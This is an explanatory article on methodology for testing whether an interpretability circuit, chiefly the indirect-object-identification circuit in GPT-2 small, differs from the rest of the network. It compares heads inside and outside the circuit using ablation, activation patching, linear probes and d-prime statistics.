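# Testing whether a circuit differs from the rest of a network in causal effect and linear decodability

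## What it means for a circuit to differ from the rest of a network

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the internals of trained neural networks to work out how they produce their answers. Many of their findings are circuits, which are small sets of a network's parts that, according to the researchers who found them, carry out a particular task, such as completing a certain kind of sentence. If they are right, a circuit's parts should differ measurably from the rest of the network. Disabling a part of the circuit should harm performance on the task more than disabling a part outside it. A much less reliable expectation is that information about the task is easier to read from the circuit's internal signals than from signals elsewhere.

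### Components and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one: 768 numbers in the case of GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. This running list is the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token and its position, and then passes through a stack of layers. The parts of each layer read the list, compute something from it and add their results back on. If *x* is the stream as it enters a layer with twelve attention heads, and *h*₁ to *h*₁₂ are the outputs of those heads, then the stream after the attention step is

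*x* + *h*₁(*x*) + *h*₂(*x*) + … + *h*₁₂(*x*).

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce that token next.

An attention head moves information between positions in the text by giving each earlier token a weight and bringing over a transformed copy of what the residual stream holds there. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. Both add their outputs to the stream, so a researcher can remove or replace one output and let the rest of the computation run. A component is any unit that allows this, which in work on circuits is usually an attention head or an MLP layer.

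A circuit is a subset of components together with a claim that they carry out a given task. Its complement is every component of the same kind that the claim leaves out. If a circuit consists of heads, its complement must also consist of heads, because comparing single heads with whole MLP layers would confound circuit membership with component type.

### The indirect object identification circuit

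*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-studied circuit in a language model. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. For example, given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should output "Mary". A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

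Their task score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts of this type, it averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one (*e* to the power 3.56). The score compares only the two names, so it doesn't measure how much probability the model gives to other words. That probability was often substantial, since the right name's probability averaged only 49%.

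GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and the circuit contains 26 of them. Wang and colleagues sort these into seven groups, three of which perform the main steps. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads signal that this name has already appeared. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the prompt, where it steers the attention of the Name Mover Heads away from "John". The Name Mover Heads then copy the name they attend to, "Mary", towards the output. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads provide another way to detect the repetition. Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying when researchers disable the regular ones, and Negative Name Mover Heads make the correct answer less likely.

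For their headline figure, Wang and colleagues switched off every head outside the circuit by mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. These prompts had the same grammar as the test prompts but used three unrelated names, so no name was the right answer. The average therefore preserves the information that a head is passing on a name, but not which name. The logit difference after ablation was about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56.

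Two details of that experiment affect any comparison between the circuit and its complement. First, Wang and colleagues worked with pairs of a head and a token position, and switched a head off at the positions where they thought it played no part. The circuit contains 1.1% of the network's pairs but 18% of its heads (26 of 144). Second, they left the MLP layers intact. The model cannot do the task when every MLP after the first layer is removed, so the circuit's 87% depends heavily on components that are in neither the circuit nor its complement of 118 heads.

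Researchers still use the circuit as a benchmark four years later. *Beyond Patching* (2026) proposes a new way to rank heads by importance and checks the ranking against these same 26 heads, which include all of its top ten.

### Interventions and linear probes

In an intervention, such as mean ablation, a researcher changes a component's activation (the numbers it outputs) while the network is running, lets everything downstream recompute, and measures how much the task score changes. The size of that change is the component's causal effect, which indicates whether the network uses the component for the task. For example, if ablating one head lowered the average logit difference from 3.56 to 2.90, that head's causal effect would be 0.66.

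A linear probe does not change the network. The researcher runs the network on many prompts, records a component's activation on each, and labels each prompt. For IOI, the label might be whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. The probe is a classifier that learns to predict the label from the activation *h*. For a label with two values, it computes a weighted sum, *w*·*h* + *b*, where *w* and *b* are learned, and predicts one value if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. Its accuracy on prompts outside its training set measures linear decodability, which is how well such a sum can recover the label.

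*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives the usual reason for restricting the probe to a linear classifier. A more flexible classifier could reach high accuracy by learning a complicated boundary that corresponds to no interpretable direction in the residual stream. It would then be hard to tell how much of the accuracy came from the network and how much from the classifier. A linear probe succeeds only if the network already represents the information in a simple way.

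A probe cannot establish that the model uses the information it decodes. Mechanistic Validity's *E02 — Linear Probe*, part of an online framework for judging claims about circuits, treats probe accuracy as an upper bound on what the model could extract linearly, not as evidence that the model does so. The problem is worse in the residual stream because information that enters it tends to stay there. A head can pick up the names in a prompt and pass them on in a form that a probe reads perfectly, even if no later component uses them. Conversely, a head may be essential to the task even though no weighted sum of its outputs recovers the label the researcher chose. The field review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* covers the first of these problems in a section whose heading describes probes as detecting correlations rather than causal variables.

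### The two-part test

The test compares the circuit with its complement, the heads outside it, in causal effect and linear decodability. It measures the causal effect of each head separately, then compares the 26 values from the circuit with the 118 from the complement using d-prime, the distance between the two groups in units of their spread. It also trains one linear probe on the activations of the circuit's heads and another on those of a control set. The control set is drawn at random from the complement, with the same number of heads as the circuit and, as far as the complement allows, the same distribution over layers. The subnetwork probe advantage is the accuracy on the circuit minus the accuracy on the control set. Both results are needed because either can be large while the other is close to zero. A circuit whose heads have much larger causal effects than the complement's, but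 whose probe accuracy is about the same as the control set's, should be described differently from one that differs on both measures.

### Why a named circuit may be nothing special

There are roughly 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 heads out of 144. A recovery of 87% for one of these sets is good evidence that it can do most of the task, but doesn't show how many of the others could do the same.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a toy model that contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds one of them will see perfect recovery and may never look for the other. A milder version of the problem appears in their own results. They also tried a naive version of the IOI circuit, with about half as many heads, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the official circuit's was 0.46 away. The naive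 circuit did worse on a stricter check. When they removed the same heads from it and from the full model, the full model's performance changed far less, which suggests that the naive circuit was missing parts on which the model could fall back. This result favors the larger circuit over the smaller one, but the same people had assembled both by hand, and the main text does not compare the circuit with random sets of 26 heads.

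*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that there can be many functionally equivalent sets of connections where there appears to be a single faithful circuit, and concludes that presenting one discovered circuit as the explanation overstates the evidence. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* finds that recovery figures depend heavily on details of the experimental set-up in three cases, one of which is the IOI circuit.

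The heads a selection method picks may not be the ones with the largest effects. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) tested this on nine tasks in a model with 1,024 heads. For each task, it selected the ten heads with the highest routing scores and checked whether they were among the hundred heads with the largest effects when ablated individually. About two thirds of the 90 selections were not. The other 31 were still well above the nine or so expected from random selection, so the routing score was clearly related to effect size.

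A head can also have a large effect for reasons that have little to do with the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found three heads that belonged to the circuits of all six tasks it studied, which included addition and indirect object identification (IOI). One of them is an attention sink, a head that puts most of its attention on a token of no particular relevance. Heads like this will raise the IOI circuit's average causal effect without making the circuit more specific to IOI.

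The remedy is to compare the circuit with another part of the network of the same size, and the difference can be large. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested a transformer with 16 heads in its first layer, four of which were candidates for a circuit. Ablating those four cut accuracy on the task from 84.3% to 15.1%, while ablating four others from the same layer left it at 84.7%. The comparison is convincing because the two ablations did nearly equal damage to ordinary text prediction, raising the loss from 1.706 to 1.823 for the candidates and to 1.802 for the controls. The control heads therefore contributed to the model's predictions, but not to its accuracy on this task. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) has a similar result for IOI, in a model that had gone through extra training to concentrate the task in fewer connections. Intervening on the circuit flipped the model's answer as predicted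 in 93% of prompt pairs, against 3% for a random set of the same size.

Without such a comparison, a drop in the score after an ablation is hard to interpret, because breaking almost any part of a network may lower the score somewhat. For this reason, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) calls for controls on held-out data to separate an effect that replicates from arbitrary disruption.

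### How established the test is

Tests of causal effect and tests of linear decodability both exist in the literature, but mostly separately, and no standard protocol combines them. Formal testing of circuits goes back at least to 2024, when *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* gave three conditions for an ideal circuit: it performs as well as the whole model, the model fails at the task without it, and it contains nothing unnecessary. All three conditions concern interventions, not linear decodability.

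D-prime comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how well an observer tells a signal from noise. Its use for circuits is more recent. The Mechanistic Validity framework, which dates from 2026, recommends it in *Criterion M4 — Sensitivity* for judging whether a method can tell the members of a published circuit from the other heads. The framework's *Measurement Theory* says that researchers report which heads are in a circuit but rarely how many heads outside it their method flags by mistake. Testing how well each head's causal effect separates the two groups is a direct application of this idea. Mechanistic Validity's *Instruments* catalogues 58 measurements in six families, with ablation and patching in the causal family and linear probes in the representational one, but it describes no test that runs both kinds of measurement on a circuit and its complement.

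In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) come closest to comparing a circuit with the rest of the network in both causal effect and linear decodability. They used interventions to find and check circuits in a transformer that writes equations, then compared linear probes on components inside and outside those circuits. They also disabled components one at a time to check that a circuit had no unnecessary components and to test another way of finding circuits, but they don't report a d-prime between the effects of components inside a circuit and those outside it.

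## Measuring the causal effect of each component

The two-part test measures each head's causal effect as the task score on an ordinary run minus the score with the head's output replaced, averaged over many prompts. The effect is positive if the head was raising the score and negative if it was lowering it. The result depends heavily on what replaces the head's output.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

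Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. This removes everything the head contributes, including parts that are the same on every prompt and unrelated to the task. It can also push the network into a state that no ordinary text produces, so some of the damage may occur because later layers receive unusual inputs.

Mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit, replaces the head's output with its average across prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on one other prompt, usually the original with the names changed. Both methods preserve what stays constant across the prompts and remove what varies.

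An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose a head's output is a single number and each unit adds 0.5 to the logit difference. The output is 4 on the original prompt, 2 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on average over the reference prompts.

| Intervention | Head's output | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 2.0 |
| Mean ablation | 3 | 0.5 |
| Resample ablation | 2 | 1.0 |

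The right effect to measure depends on what counts as part of the task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* recommends zero ablation for IOI if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should include only the mechanism that determines which name. Most claims about the IOI circuit are about which name the model outputs, so mean or resample ablation suits them better.

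The same paper demonstrates this in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One connection carries only the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys the positions, so the connection looks essential, but resample ablation replaces them with identical positions from another prompt, so the connection appears to do nothing.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations between a run on a clean prompt and a run on a corrupted one. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean run removes a signal, and is the same operation as resample ablation. Copying from the clean run into the corrupted run restores the signal, and researchers usually report the result as a fraction:

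effect = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score).

An effect of 0 means restoring the head's output recovers none of the difference between the clean and corrupted scores, and 1 means it recovers all of it. If the model scores 3.5 on the clean prompt and −0.5 on the corrupted one, and restoring the invented head's output from 2 to 4 raises the corrupted score to 0.5, the effect is (0.5 + 0.5) / (3.5 + 0.5) = 0.25.

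The scores should be averaged over prompts before the division, because a prompt with a denominator close to zero can dominate an average of per-prompt ratios. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* found individual prompts with recoveries in the tens of thousands of percent when it divided prompt by prompt. Dividing the averages gives every head the same denominator, so the division doesn't change the ranking of the heads.

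Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* gives this formula and calls it a measure of necessity, which is questionable because restoring a head tests whether it is sufficient to bring the score back. Removing the head tests whether the model needs it. If either of two heads can do a job alone, restoring one has an effect but removing one does not. The reverse is true if the job requires both.

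### Removing a signal and restoring it

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of restoring and removing the signal at every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. The corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names. For the Name Mover Head L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), restoring the signal raised the logit difference by 2.575, but removing it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. L9H9 ranked first of the 144 heads by restoration and twelfth by removal.

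They define the interaction as the removal effect minus the restoration effect. For L9H9, it is −2.281. The interaction measures how much a head's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. It is zero in the invented example because each unit of output always has an effect of 0.5. In a real transformer, later layers respond to combinations of signals, so the effect of one head's output depends on the outputs of the other heads.

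Restoration can also miss heads that affect the answer. All nine Duplicate Token, Previous Token and Induction Heads ranked in the top 26 by removal, but only one did by restoration. These heads influence the answer through other heads, so restoring one of them has little effect while the others are still processing a prompt in which no name repeats.

How much the effects in the two directions differ depends on the corrupted prompts. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted prompts by swapping the two names, the rank correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.919. With three unrelated names it was 0.509, and only 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. But swapping has the drawback that a name still occurs twice in the prompt, and ranking components by removal would then leave all four Induction Heads outside the top 26.

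### How much the other choices matter

In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* listed six choices researchers make when they measure causal effects by intervening on a network: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them (edges), what value to insert, which token positions to intervene on, whether to remove or restore the signal, and whether to intervene on the circuit or the rest of the network. No two of the seven earlier papers it compared had made all the same choices.

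It then varied some of these for the IOI circuit, whose published recovery is 87%. Ablating edges instead of heads gave much higher recovery, with a median well above 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Recovery was lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when every token position was ablated instead of only those outside the circuit. It rose with the number of reference prompts, and was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. Even with the method fixed, recovery varied by up to 50 percentage points across the middle half of the prompts.

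Those figures describe a whole circuit, but measuring a single head involves most of the same choices. The two-part test compares heads, so the unit should be heads rather than edges. Choosing token positions is harder. Wang and colleagues specify positions for the heads in their circuit, but the heads outside it have no equivalent positions. Ablating every head at all positions treats the two groups alike.

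Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, explains why patching and ablation effects differ. In a simple additive model, zero ablation measures the level of a component's output on one prompt, while patching measures the contrast between two prompts. If the invented head's output were 4 on both prompts, ablation would have an effect of 2.0 and patching would have none. If its output were 1 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, the effects would be 0.5 and 2.0. The size of one effect therefore doesn't limit the size of the other. Khemais also compared the two methods on circuits for five IOI prompt pairs in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, where the gap ranged from 0.224 to 0.852 on a scale where 1 is full recovery, though five pairs are too few to establish a typical gap.

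In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared swapping a layer's output with zeroing it, using factual recall in GPT-2 small. The model completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When they replaced the first MLP layer's output with its output on a prompt about the Cologne Carnival, "Yahoo" fell from first place to 95th. Over 500 prompt pairs, this layer ranked only ninth of the model's 24 attention and MLP layers by zero ablation, but first by their comparison of swapping with zeroing. Swapping its output did 2.31 times as much damage as zeroing it, by a measure based on squared changes in the score. On IOI, zeroing the same layer did more damage than swapping, so no fixed factor converts one effect into the other.

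Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these interventions on one scale. Let *m* be the average of an activation on the clean and corrupted prompts, Δ the corrupted value minus the clean one, and *v* the value inserted. The dose is then

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ.

A dose of +1 leaves the clean value in place, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 inserts the corrupted value. For the head in the table, *m* is 3 and Δ is −2, so mean ablation is a dose of 0, resample ablation −1 and zero ablation −3. Zeroing this head therefore does far more than remove its information about the task. Because Δ is in the denominator, prompts where Δ is close to 0 can receive extreme doses. An average over prompts may therefore combine very different doses, even though the researcher applied the same ablation each time.

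### Heads that lower the score

The IOI circuit includes two Negative Name Mover Heads, L10H7 and L11H10. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured removal effects of −1.25 and −0.83 for them, so removing either head improves the model's performance on the task. Both heads are clearly involved in the task, but in a signed average their negative effects offset the positive effects of heads that help.

Suppose that a circuit has three heads with effects of 1.2, 0.6 and −1.2, and that three heads outside it have effects of 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The signed averages are 0.2 and 0, which makes the groups look similar, but the averages of the absolute values are 1.0 and about 0.07.

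Absolute effects fit the claim that the circuit's heads matter to the task, whether they help or hurt, while signed effects fit the narrower claim that they help. A researcher should choose between them before seeing the results, and can report both. With absolute values, random errors no longer cancel, so a head with no true effect will still get a small positive number. Averaging over prompts before taking the absolute value keeps this error small.

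### Backup heads and group effects

Removing an important head sometimes does little damage because other heads compensate. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablated three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small together, and the average logit difference of 2.57 changed by only 0.28. When they also ablated the eight Backup Name Mover Heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects. Measuring one head at a time therefore underestimates the importance of both groups, because the backups compensate when Name Movers are removed and contribute less when the Name Movers are intact.

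To fix this, they measured the effect of every remaining head twice, with the Name Movers intact and with them ablated, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. They scored each ranking by the probability that a random backup head ranks above a random other head, where chance is 0.5. Ranking by single ablation scored 0.603, and ranking by growth in effect scored 0.941. When they instead ablated other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the score was only about 0.40, so the growth is a response to losing the Name Movers in particular.

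Only some of the heads labeled as backups behave this way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the removal effect of L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the Name Movers were removed, and that L11H2 went from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). But the effects of L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, three of the four backups that most resemble Name Movers, changed by at most 0.02. These three seem to work alongside the Name Movers all the time.

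Ahmad and colleagues dispute that any component takes over. They argue that some components in the intact model counteract the Name Movers' signal in proportion to its strength. Ablation removes the signal, so these components counteract less and the score falls less than expected. The components they studied respond linearly, whereas a component that switched on only after a loss would show no response below some threshold. Most of their evidence comes from true-or-false questions in four larger models, but seven of the ten IOI heads that their intervention could reach in GPT-2 small followed the same pattern. Under either account, ablating a Name Mover alone understates its contribution to the score.

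Adding up the effects of individual components doesn't give the effect of the group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit contributed 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit was intact. With the circuit ablated, they pushed the output toward the wrong name, so ablating them as well raised the logit difference by 1.08.

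The single-head effects can remain the main measurement for the two-part test. Measuring them again with the Name Movers already ablated will show whether backup heads are masking part of the difference between the circuit and the rest of the network. This second set needs to cover the remaining heads in both groups, since a backup may lie outside the published circuit.

### Variation across prompts

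An average effect can hide large differences between prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact patching effects for the edges of GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. Averaging over 100 independent prompts would still give a standard error of only about 5% of the mean.

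Exact patching takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the score. The standard deviation of the EAP estimates often exceeded their mean. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the clean and corrupted inputs.

Méloux and colleagues then tested whether EAP-IG finds the same circuit when the prompts change. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. Across three models and three tasks, circuits from bootstrap samples (prompts drawn with replacement from one dataset) had an average overlap of 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges. The average overlap was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased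 prompts, although they paraphrased prompts for only two of the tasks. It is surprising that bootstrap samples gave the lowest overlap, since a bootstrap sample is supposed to imitate a new dataset.

For IOI alone, the bootstrap overlap was 0.67 in GPT-2 small and 0.39 in Llama-3.2-1B. Both are below 0.8, the tentatively suggested minimum for calling a circuit stable. These results don't apply directly to the effects of individual heads, because they concern edges and include the step of selecting a circuit, where a tiny change in score can move an edge across the threshold. They are still a good reason to use exact patching where possible, which takes little compute for 144 heads.

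### What to record

Researchers should report enough detail for a reader to repeat the measurement. For the intervention, this includes the replacement value, the token positions, the direction, and any other heads ablated at the same time. They should also give the formula for the metric, including any normalization and whether the effects are signed. For the prompts, they should report the templates, the number of prompts, the corruption method, and the reference set for mean ablation. They should also identify the prompts they used to find the circuit, since those should not be reused for this measurement.

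Each head's effect also needs a confidence interval. Guo and colleagues use a paired bootstrap. For ablation effects, this means drawing a new sample of prompts with replacement, keeping each prompt's clean and ablated scores together, and recomputing the effect. After 1,000 repeats, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Using the same draws for every head allows comparisons between heads within each draw. The IOI prompts come from only 15 templates, and prompts from one template are likely to behave alike, so resampling whole templates is safer than resampling individual prompts. Saving the score for every head on every prompt lets others recompute the intervals, or switch between signed and absolute effects, without rerunning the model.

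## Computing d-prime from the causal effects

The two-part test uses d-prime (d′) to measure how far the causal effects of the circuit's 26 heads lie from those of the complement's 118. D-prime has several formulas, and on the same set of effects, one can give more than three times the value of another.

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory describes decisions based on noisy evidence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science article on the theory uses a memory experiment as an example. A participant studies 25 faces, then sees them again mixed with 25 new ones, and calls each face old or new. Calling an old face old is a hit, and calling a new face old is a false alarm. Old faces usually feel more familiar, but some new faces feel more familiar than some old ones, so the participant has to choose a level of familiarity, called the criterion, and answer "old" for faces above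 it.

Suppose a cautious participant has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, while an eager one has rates of 98% and 50%. The cautious participant gets 84% of the faces right and the eager one only 74%, which looks like a difference in memory. To find out whether it is, d′ converts each rate to a z-score:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here a share *p* of a normal distribution lies below z(*p*), measured in standard deviations from the mean. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Both participants have a d′ of about 2, so their memories are equally good, but the eager one says "old" more readily.

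The same method works for language models' decisions. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models with nearly equal accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) on a test of when to call an outside tool. One rarely called the tool, and the other called it on most examples.

Circuit heads correspond to the old faces, complement heads to the new faces, and a head's causal effect to familiarity. If the researcher flags every head whose effect is above some cut-off, the hit rate is the share of circuit heads flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of complement heads flagged. The researcher has all 144 effects and can measure the distance between the two distributions directly, whereas psychologists can't observe familiarity and have to infer the distance from the two rates.

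### The two formulas

The direct formula is

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2),

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the circuit's effects, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those of the complement's. The denominator is the square root of the average of the two variances.

The two formulas agree if both sets of effects are normal with the same standard deviation σ. For a cut-off *t*, z(hit rate) is then (μ₁ − *t*)/σ and z(false-alarm rate) is (μ₂ − *t*)/σ. Subtracting one from the other leaves (μ₁ − μ₂)/σ, so the choice of cut-off makes no difference. If the standard deviations differ, *t* no longer cancels:

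z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = (μ₁ − *t*)/σ₁ − (μ₂ − *t*)/σ₂.

The direct formula also has a simple relation to AUROC, the probability that a random circuit head has a larger effect than a random complement head. (The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off moves.) If both sets of effects are normal, the difference between a random circuit head and a random complement head is also normal, with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². The probability that this difference is positive is

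AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2),

where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a z-score back into a share. A d′ of 0 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance, a d′ of 1 to 0.76, and a d′ of 2 to 0.92. This relation doesn't require equal standard deviations, which is a good reason to prefer the averaged variance. Psychologists have a separate name, *d*ₐ, for the version that allows unequal variances.

### A worked example

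Suppose that ablating a circuit head lowers the logit difference by 0.40 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30 across the 26 heads. For the other 118 heads, the mean is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.08. These numbers are invented, but the means are close to two reported in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, which measured effects in log-probability instead of logit difference. The five GPT-2 small heads with the largest effects on a copying task had a mean effect of 0.412 on held-out prompts, while random sets of five heads averaged 0.029.

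| Formula | d′ |
|---|---|
| Difference in means / circuit's SD (0.30) | 1.2 |
| Difference in means / root of averaged variance (0.22) | 1.7 |
| Difference in means / size-weighted pooled SD (0.15) | 2.5 |
| Difference in means / complement's SD (0.08) | 4.6 |
| Hit and false-alarm rates, cut-off 0.05 | 1.4 |
| Hit and false-alarm rates, cut-off 0.15 | 2.3 |

Every formula uses the same difference in means, 0.37. The d-prime values vary so much because the circuit's effects are almost four times as spread out as the complement's, and each formula weights the two spreads differently. AUROC is 0.88 if the effects are normally distributed.

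The size-weighted version is Cohen's *d*, a standard measure of effect size. It weights each group's variance by the number of members minus one, so here 82% of the weight falls on the complement. With groups of equal size, it would match the averaged-variance formula. Cohen's *d* is harder to compare across networks because it depends on the size of the complement. If the complement had 1,180 heads with the same mean and standard deviation, Cohen's *d* would rise from 2.5 to 4.1, even though the circuit and the typical head outside it would be unchanged.

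A published Cohen's *d* for an ablation may also use a different spread. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated features inside a transformer trained on gene activity and recorded the change in each later feature as Cohen's *d*, keeping values above 0.5. The spread there is across cells, the model's inputs, rather than across heads as in the two-part test, so a large value means that one ablation has a consistent effect across cells.

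The rate-based values of d′ depend on the cut-off. At 0.15, a researcher would flag about 21 of the 26 circuit heads and 8 of the others. At 0.05, the counts would be about 23 and 47. Each increase of 0.1 in the cut-off adds 0.92 to d′ in this example. At a cut-off of 0.40, the formula gives 4.6, the same value as dividing by the complement's standard deviation, even though half of the circuit's heads fall below the cut-off.

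Readers can learn very little from "d′ = 2.5" without the formula. The averaged-variance version is the best default because it needs no cut-off and doesn't change with the size of the complement. The means and standard deviations should appear next to it so that readers can compute whichever version they prefer.

### Rates of 0 and 1

Researchers also could not obtain the d-prime of 4.6 at a cut-off of 0.40 from real counts. It requires a false-alarm rate of about two in a million, and there are only 118 heads. In practice the false-alarm count would be zero, and z(0) is minus infinity. A hit rate of 1 causes a similar problem, because z(1) is plus infinity.

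The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total:

hit rate = (hits + 0.5) / (circuit heads + 1),

false-alarm rate = (false alarms + 0.5) / (complement heads + 1).

In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) needed the correction for a model that inspects photographs of buildings after earthquakes. The model flagged 10 of 37 unsafe buildings and none of the 28 others, so d′ was infinite before the correction and 1.52 after. Zhou corrects both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate whenever either is 0 or 1, because correcting only one would bias the criterion estimate.

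For the invented circuit at a cut-off of 0.40, 13 hits and no false alarms give a corrected d′ of 2.6. If every circuit head were above the cut-off and every other head below it, the corrected rates would be 26.5/27 and 0.5/119, and d′ would be about 4.7. This is the highest value possible with 26 circuit heads and 118 others, however wide the gap between the two groups' effects. The maximum depends only on the number of heads in each group. It is about 4.1 for a circuit of 5 heads in the same model, and about 6.2 for a circuit of 260 heads out of 1,440. Near the maximum, a single head can change d′ considerably. In the 26-head circuit, one false alarm lowers it from 4.7 to 4.3.

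The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a different correction, which replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 0.5/*N* and a rate of 0 with 0.5/*N*, where *N* is the number of items in that group. For perfect separation of 26 heads from the other 118, it gives a d-prime of 4.70 instead of 4.72, so the choice of correction hardly matters here. The article also advises fixing an experiment that has many extreme rates, for instance by adding trials. This doesn't work for circuits, because more prompts make each head's effect more precise but GPT-2 small still has only 144 heads. The direct formula has no ceiling set by the number of heads, which is another reason to use it.

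### Errors in the measured effects

The spread among measured effects includes some measurement error, so d′ partly depends on how many prompts the researcher used. Suppose the complement's measured effects have a standard deviation of 0.08, and the choice of prompts contributes error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Variances add, so the true standard deviation is √(0.08² − 0.05²), or about 0.062. With enough prompts to remove this error, the d′ that divides by the complement's standard deviation would be 5.9 instead of 4.6. The averaged-variance d′ would barely change, even if the circuit's effects had the same error, because most of its denominator comes from real differences among the circuit's heads. Recomputing d′ for each bootstrap sample of prompts gives an interval that reflects this source of error.

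A poorly chosen task score can distort d′ more than noise can. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, GPT-2 small got 0.0% on the arithmetic problems, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. A d′ computed from those effects could not reveal a circuit even if there were one. The model got 99.5% on the copying task, where an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its answer. The log-probability of the right answer still varied on both tasks, which makes it a better basis for d′ than accuracy. The logit difference has the same advantage.

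The same paper describes a bug that would invalidate the calculation. In GPT-2, the attention block passes the outputs of its twelve heads through a matrix that mixes them, then adds the result to the residual stream. An existing implementation zeroed a head-sized slice after this mixing, which removed part of every head's output instead of all of one head's. The resulting effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A researcher with this bug would probably find a d′ near zero and might attribute it to the circuit rather than the bug.

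### Heavy-tailed effects

Measured causal effects are rarely normally distributed. *Representations in Motion* (2026) patched attention heads one at a time and found that most had little or no effect on the model's answer, while a few in the middle layers had a large effect. In the copying results, the averages above also imply that five heads account for about half of the sum of all 144 single-head effects. Kendiukhov found a long tail in a related quantity, the number of later features that each ablation changed. The median was 284, but 72 of the 4,065 ablations changed more than 1,000 features, and one changed 2,138.

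Such tails can cause d′ to fall when a circuit becomes more important to the task, making the circuit appear harder to tell apart from the rest of the network. Suppose that one of the 26 heads in the worked example has an effect of 1.0, and that its effect rises to 4.0 while everything else stays the same. The circuit's mean effect rises from 0.40 to 0.52, but its standard deviation rises from 0.30 to 0.76, so the averaged-variance d′ falls from 1.7 to 0.9.

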